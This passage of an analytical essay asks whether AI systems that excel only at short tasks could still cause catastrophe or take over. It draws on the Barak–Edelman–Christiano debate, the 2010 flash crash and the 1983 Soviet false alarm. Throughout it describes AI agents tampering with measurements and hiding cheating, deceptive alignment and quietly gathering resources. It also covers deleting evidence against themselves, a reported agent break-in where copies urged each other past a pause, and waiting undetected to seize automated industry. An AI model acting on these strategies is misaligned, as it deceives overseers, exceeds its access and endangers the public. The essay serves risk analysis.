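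AISI estimates from METR's results that the length of software tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. On AISI's own hacking tasks, the doubling time was 4.7 months until February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend and solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks take experts eight hours or more, so estimates near that length are very uncertain.

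AI is no longer good only at short tasks, if "short" means a few minutes of human work. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or roughly seven doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes 4.2 months, then in roughly two and a half years models would complete year-long tasks about half the time. But AISI warns that its trend is neither a prediction nor a law, and this calculation combines a doubling time measured at 80% reliability with a 16-hour figure for 50% reliability.

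A task can take a year of human work without requiring anyone to plan a year ahead. Translating a very long novel might take 2,000 hours, but the translator never has to forecast anything. Choosing which trees to plant in an orchard might take an afternoon, but the owner may not find out for ten years whether the choice was good. METR and AISI test tasks whose results somebody can check soon after the model finishes, so Barak and Edelman would call these tasks short-term however much work they take. A model could do well on all of them and still have no advantage in predicting what voters or competitors will do several years ahead.

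But long projects may require less of this foresight than they seem to, especially if Christiano is right that long-range planning is mostly short stretches of thinking. He also mentions the view that nearly every long task gives useful feedback along the way to someone who knows what to look for. A founder who wants a successful company in ten years can see within weeks whether customers like the product. Christiano considers it an open question how much of the work, such as forming new concepts or understanding a field deeply, really takes a long time.

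Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay described how this could work. A system writes a plan for maximising a company's profits over many years, carries out the first step, and then writes a new plan. Its only goals are the short-term ones of writing a good plan and completing the next step, but it behaves as if it cared about the distant future. Edelman answered that such a system seemed closer to a long-term AI than a short-term one. That may be right by definition, but developers could then turn a short-term system into something close to a long-term one just by running it repeatedly. Such a system would still predict badly beyond the predictability limit, and would have to keep correcting its course.

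### How training on short tasks could produce longer aims

Barak and Edelman think that a system trained on short tasks will usually keep to short-term goals. Their example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word. Once a model has written "blah" ten times, the next word is very easy to predict, so a model that maximized its total score would get a few bad scores at the start and then write "blah" forever. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

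Christiano replied that a system could develop longer-term aims when people correct its mistakes. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it for how well each program performs in its first hour of use. The company could judge the code by reading it instead, but running a program usually reveals more. However, the AI can also earn the reward by tampering with the measurements, such as by hiding error messages or deleting users' complaints.

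A month later, the company discovers the deleted complaints and trains the AI not to delete them. The AI might learn to leave the measurements alone, or it might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that the company would eventually discover. In the second case, it would be taking account of what people will find out a month later, even though its task still lasts an hour. It would also have a reason to stop people from ever finding out, and could use its fast capabilities to do so.

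The company could get the same result without training on the mistakes. Suppose 95 of 100 AI systems care only about the next hour, while five care about the long run. The 95 cheat whenever it helps them within the hour, and the company eventually notices and discards them. The remaining five behaved well because they cared about the long run. In 2022, Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that spoiled measurements would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

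He also described a problem called deceptive alignment. An AI that had acquired a long-term goal during training would have a reason to perform well, because developers might otherwise change the goal. Its good behaviour would look the same as that of an AI that simply did its job. He gave a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem early enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. Neither problem requires an AI that plans better than people over long periods.

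Edelman doubted that tampering could stay hidden for long. A company that relies on false measurements loses money, much as it would with a dishonest employee, so it has good reason to find the cause. Another reader feared that companies would train away only the visible symptoms, because each would save money immediately while everyone shared the later risk, as happens when doctors overprescribe antibiotics. Barak suggested giving separate AI systems simple, measurable goals and having them check one another's work. Christiano thought this might work, but compared it to laypeople supervising senior engineers who care only about looking good that day.

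The events of 2026 support Christiano's claim that systems will learn to spoil measurements. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced them. In July the agents tried to manipulate the scoring program and alter records to hide their cheating. There is much less evidence that correction produced longer-term aims. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and most of what they did was aimed at passing a test. OpenAI's response includes closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning and more training. If Christiano is right, that training may remove only the cheating that the monitors catch.

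### Gathering resources without a detailed plan

A planner who can't foresee the next ten years can still prepare for them by gathering resources. In a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, one reader argued that an AI with a harmful long-term goal might do this. Money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal, so the AI wouldn't have to start with a particular takeover plan. Its behaviour might not look suspicious, because companies and ambitious people gather the same things. Once it had enough, it could take control in one decisive move. The reader thought this might work even if the AI were worse than humans at long-term planning.

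This seems a better use of fast capabilities than the plan with nanotechnology, because each gain helps with the next and the AI can change direction whenever something fails. But resources are hard to keep. Suppose that in each round an AI has a 90% chance of doubling its resources and a 10% chance of being discovered and losing everything. After ten rounds, it has a 35% chance of having 1,024 times what it started with, and otherwise has nothing. It could improve its odds by keeping its resources in separate places, so that one discovery doesn't expose the rest, or by earning money legally, which is safer but probably slower.

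Edelman asked why an AI would be more likely to succeed at this than people with the same ambition and AI tools of their own. Barak likewise thinks that a deceptive AI with no advantage in long-term planning would be one more power-seeker in a world that already has many. The means people use against one another, such as alliances, government oversight and the threat of retaliation, could then work against the AI too. Edelman adds the condition that the AI is not significantly more capable than the people opposing it.

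An AI with a large advantage over short periods might not meet that condition, even if it planned no better than a human. It could also act in many places at once, as the 700 agents did. A human conspirator has to recruit every helper and risks betrayal each time. Copies of an AI don't always work well together, but they may be easy to recruit. During the July attack, one agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

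## Which outcomes can be completed quickly and which cannot

How much an AI gains from working quickly depends on the outcome it pursues. Some outcomes take only minutes once somebody decides to act, while others include a step that takes months or years however quickly anybody thinks. Seven hundred agents can search for security flaws faster than one, but they can't make concrete harden sooner or keep a voter persuaded until an election months away.

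### Five questions for sorting outcomes

1. Does anyone have to build or transport something? The engineer on night duty only has to open a switch. Supplying the city from a new power station would take years.
2. Must many people keep cooperating? The engineer has to cooperate for a minute, but a government needs soldiers, tax collectors and clerks to come to work every day.
3. Must a belief persist? It doesn't matter if the engineer realises an hour later that the caller lied. The voter has to stay persuaded until she votes.
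4. Must somebody learn something by experiment? A thief already knows how to spend money, but nobody knows whether a new drug works until people have taken it.
5. Can others reverse the outcome?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is yes, the outcome will usually be slow. The answer to the fifth shows whether a quick result is also likely to last. If others can reverse the result, the AI has to stop them, usually by keeping people cooperative or deceived for longer.

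The questions apply only to the work that remains. A missile takes years to build, but that time doesn't matter if the missile is already in its silo.

| Outcome | Build or transport? | Continued cooperation? | Lasting belief? | Experiments? | Reversible? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen payment | No | No | For minutes or days | No | Sometimes | Banks can recover the money only until the thieves have moved it out of reach |
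| A leaked secret | No | No | No | No | No | Nobody can make readers forget it, though the owner can change a leaked password |
| A market crash | No | No | For minutes | No | Often | If only prices have changed, buyers return and exchanges can cancel trades |
| A nuclear launch on a false alarm | No | No | For minutes | No | No | The missiles already exist, and nobody can undo the explosions |
| A changed election | No | Many people must act once | Until polling day | Probably | At the next election | The conversations are short, but their effect has to survive until people vote |
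| Lasting control of a state | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Soldiers and officials can stop obeying at any time |
| An industrial base that runs without people | Yes | Until it is finished | Among the builders | Yes | Until it can defend and repair itself | Mines, power stations and chip factories must all work together before the last worker leaves |

An AI with only fast capabilities could complete any of the first four outcomes if it got the access it needed. The election is harder to classify, because an AI could hold all its conversations in the final days. The last two outcomes are slow by nearly every measure.

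### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, share prices in the United States collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, quotes the official account of how it began. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investment firm started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These futures track an index of 500 large American companies. The firm's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, when the firm also took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

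Chilton (2010), a member of the commission that regulates American futures markets, said in *Crash Cart* that the flash crash of May 2010 had no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and sellers were already struggling to find buyers when an automated program began selling futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume. High-speed trading firms probably bought the first of these contracts, but such firms don't hold large positions for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their own holdings by only about 2,000. All this trading increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

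Whether such a loop levels off or keeps growing depends on how often each contract changes hands. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If each contract it sells changes hands five times in the next minute, its sales add 5 × 9%, or 45%, of one minute's volume to the next, and total volume levels off at about 1.8 times what it would otherwise be. If each contract changes hands 12 times, the sales add 108%, and volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell or somebody interrupts it.

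At 2:45:28, after the price of the contracts had fallen by more than 1% in about half a second, the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. Within three minutes of reopening, the price had risen by nearly 4%, according to *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010). Duffy chaired CME Group, which runs the exchange, so he had an interest in crediting the pause. He points out that individual shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling for minutes. But many of those shares were also harder to sell, so the comparison doesn't show how much the pause helped. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that prices recovered when investors who wanted to hold the contracts started buying. The pause may have helped simply by giving those investors time to act.

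WatersTechnology's *Flash Crash One Year Later* (2011) reports that $1 trillion of the market's value disappeared for a few minutes on May 6, 2010, but that shares had regained most of their losses by 3:07 p.m. The main indices closed about 3% down. The CFTC and SEC, the two American market regulators, report in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) that more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of moments before. The rule for halting the whole market was not triggered, because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10% and, at that time of day, only a 20% fall would have stopped trading.

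The exchanges then cancelled share trades at prices 60% or more away from those before the crash, as the SEC (2010) describes. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $10 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $20 did not. Cancellations can also hurt a trader who buys shares at $10 and immediately sells them at $30, because he owes shares he doesn't have if only his purchase is cancelled. Many share trades were still unsettled four days later, according to CME Group.

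About five weeks after the Flash Crash, regulators approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. They later banned the placeholder offers that had let some trades happen at absurd prices, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. Trading across the whole market now stops after a fall of 7%, and again at 13% and 20%, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. An AI trying to repeat the crash would have to get past these safeguards. It might still make money from a brief fall, but to keep prices down it would have to damage the companies themselves or keep investors convinced for weeks that it had.

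### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The computers indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains why the Soviet Union relied on such a new warning system. Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which left the country's leaders at most 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites watching the American missile fields could extend this to perhaps 30 minutes.

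Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. For a short time near the autumn equinox, the sun, an American missile base in Montana and the satellite were in line, and high clouds above the base could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. Its sensors picked up the reflected light, which looked like the hot exhaust of a missile.

Petrov had reasons to believe the alarm. Less than four weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner carrying 269 people, and relations with the United States were very tense. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. Instead, he judged it false because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

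Some invented numbers illustrate how strongly a warning of only five missiles pointed to a fault. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night is one in 100,000, and the chance of a fault that looks like one is one in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, a fault is then 100 times as likely as an attack. If only one attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while faults usually show just a few, a fault becomes about 10,000 times as likely as an attack.

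Someone who forged an alarm could avoid both clues by showing hundreds of missiles and altering the radar data too. If the radar also has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault, and the two systems fail independently, both will fail on the same night only once in a million nights. An officer who saw hundreds of missiles on both systems, and didn't suspect tampering, should then think an attack ten times as likely as a double fault. Careful reasoning would lead him to the wrong answer. The forger would first have to get into two military systems, though, and nobody outside the armed forces can say how hard that is. (A year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the missile fields from a different angle. This protects against reflections but not against forged data.)

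Petrov could not launch anything himself, and specialists disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. Some believe that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Others reply that there were at least three levels of command between the bunker and a decision, and that the Soviet Union planned to fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. If so, the alarm could at worst have led to a preliminary order that made the forces ready to retaliate. The second account better fits what is known of Soviet procedure, so the plan to wait was probably at least as important a protection as Petrov's judgement.

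The futures exchange lost almost nothing by waiting, so it could let a computer impose a pause. A government that expects an attack to destroy its missiles on the ground has a strong reason not to wait even 15 minutes. If enough of its missiles would survive, such as those on submarines, it can wait for proof that the attack is real, and a short deception achieves much less.

### Destroying takes one act and steering takes many

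A single push can break up a finished 500-piece jigsaw but can't assemble one, because only one arrangement of the pieces counts as finished. Almost any other arrangement counts as broken, so the person who breaks it doesn't need to know where any piece will land. Releasing something is similar, in that someone who publishes a secret doesn't need to control who reads it afterward.

Steering the world towards a chosen state is harder than disrupting it, because other people and accidents keep interfering. For example, a ruler might have a 5% chance each week of facing a crisis, such as a mutiny or a bank run, that will end his rule unless he resolves it. If he resolves 99% of these crises, he has about a 77% chance of still ruling after ten years. If he resolves only 90%, his chance is about 7%. Someone who wants to overthrow him and doesn't care who replaces him has to succeed only once.

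An AI that outperforms people only over short periods might handle each crisis in a longer plan very well and correct its course after each short step. But to complete a ten-year plan, it would have to do so for all 520 weeks and keep its access to the people and systems involved. Destruction that it completed quickly would last even if somebody switched it off an hour later.

Some things, however, are very hard to destroy because they exist in many places, such as a popular book or the human species. Some constructive acts also need no correction afterwards. If a scientist publishes a cure, it remains available without further effort from her. Once everyone in a country drives on the right, nobody wants to be the first to drive on the left. An AI trying to shape the future without staying in control could look for self-maintaining states like these. But such states must either suit the people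 who live in them or leave those people no way out, and persuading or forcing a whole society into one is rarely quick.

### Who would choose a fast, irreversible act

An agent could start a nuclear war in a few minutes, and the war would probably influence everything that happened for a century afterwards. But the agent might have almost no control over what that influence was. It could not predict who would survive, what the survivors would want or who would govern them. If human affairs are as sensitive to small differences as chaotic systems are, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict these things.

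This makes such acts unattractive to most agents with a particular long-term goal. Suppose a political party has a 30% chance of governing in 20 years. If the state collapsed, the party would be one of five factions equally likely to govern, so causing a collapse would reduce its chance to 20%. A party that started with a 5% chance would increase its chance to 20%. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next week might also improve its chances by causing a collapse.

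Someone who wants destruction for its own sake, out of hatred for example, doesn't need to control what happens afterwards. Such a person could use an AI that had no destructive goal of its own. An agent might also care only about something that will be over before the consequences arrive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn how a test's scoring program worked, and nothing suggests that they had plans for the company afterwards.

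An agent can also cause an outcome it didn't choose. The investment firm in 2010 wanted to reduce its risk, and nobody designed the Soviet warning system to raise a false alarm. So asking who would want a catastrophe is a poor way to judge the risk of accidents. A fast AI could cause more accidents by acting before anyone can check its actions.

Some destructive acts do predictably benefit the AI. If an AI deletes the only copy of the evidence against it, it is better off whatever happens later. It may also gain by threatening to do something it would hate to do. But to keep benefiting from a threat, it has to keep its victims frightened and obedient, which is a slow outcome by the second and third questions.

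An AI that wants to go on existing has a further reason to avoid large-scale destruction. It needs electricity, replacement chips and people to repair its computers. If it killed those people or destroyed the power stations, it would soon stop running. Causing a general catastrophe would make sense for such an AI only once an industrial base could run without people, which is the slowest outcome in the table. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that misjudges how much it depends on people, or that expects to be shut down anyway.

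### Delays that thinking cannot remove

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how quickly AI can change things. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them has taken more than two decades because developers can't let them crash millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI needs knowledge that only experiments on people or organisations can provide, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works. Societies probably won't allow many more such experiments just because an AI could analyse the results faster.

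Changing institutions can take as long as running experiments. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little to raise productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep overall control themselves.

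This argument is strong for the last two rows of the table and much weaker for the first four. Factory owners have to adopt a technology before it helps them, but a thief can use it without his victim reorganising anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover the nuclear case. They do predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are right, holding on to a state would be even harder, because it often requires people to act against their own interests. In experiments, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, but this hardly tests the prediction because the donors had less than a pound at stake.

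Other critics of takeover scenarios emphasise how long it takes to build complicated machines. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and equip. More thinking doesn't always speed up discovery either. Researchers publish over a hundred times as many academic articles a year as they did 70 years ago, yet science has not obviously accelerated. The critics add that an AI recruiting people through a human front man would depend on his loyalty, and that governments can freeze the money it uses to pay its helpers.

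Those who take the scenarios more seriously reply that human schedules are a poor guide to how quickly something can be done. People who compete to finish a video game as fast as possible take far less time than ordinary good players, even under the same rules, because they already know what to do. They add that a superintelligence would need only one advanced technology where intelligence can largely replace experiments, and it could look for one among many, including fusion and genetic engineering. The number of options is a reasonable point, but it doesn't show that intelligence can largely replace experiments in any of them.

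The journalist Timothy Lee debated how many tests an AI would need with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He accepted that a million AIs, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers, but said somebody would still have to build and test it. When someone suggested that simulations could in principle replace the tests, Lee replied that every simulation simplifies the world, and that only a physical test can show whether the simplifications were safe. A supplier might also send a part that differs from its description. One reader answered that engineers use simulations and past experience to design skyscrapers that stand up the first time. The reader's best point was that an AI could move too fast for people to keep up without eliminating tests, as long as it needed few enough of them.

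Whether a project can work the first time seems to depend on how much people already know about similar projects. Skyscrapers work the first time because engineers have built thousands of tall buildings and understand the materials. Nobody has comparable data on molecular machines that copy themselves, so an AI would have to collect much of it first.

A hypothetical project takes ten years, with four spent on thinking and six on 12 consecutive tests of six months each. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in about a day and a half, but the project would still take six years. If better designs reduced the number of tests from 12 to three, it would take a year and a half. Running the three tests at the same time would shorten it to six months, but the AI would need three sets of equipment and couldn't use the first result to improve the second test. Needing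 fewer tests therefore shortens the project by a larger factor than thinking faster does.

Lee also pointed out that much of what an AI would need to know is not written down. It is spread among the employees of many companies, and some of it is skill they couldn't put into words. An AI could ask them, but if a stranger asked many people at one company oddly specific questions, they would probably tell each other and stop answering.

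### Waiting instead of hurrying

An AI that can wait may not have to shorten a delay. It doesn't age, and it could do nothing suspicious for years while a slow process finished. But it has to survive undiscovered until then. If it has a 2% chance each month of being found or replaced, it has about a 30% chance of lasting five years and about a 9% chance of lasting ten. Its rivals also improve in the meantime, so an advantage that is overwhelming today may be ordinary by the time the process is complete.

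These odds are much better for an AI that people want to keep. A company may run a useful system for many years without suspecting anything, and may give it more access over time. People may also do the slow work themselves. If companies build automated mines, power stations and chip factories because they are profitable, an AI only needs a way to take them over at the end, not a plan for building them. The last row of the table would then be more like the row for the nuclear launch, where the slow part was finished before the night began.
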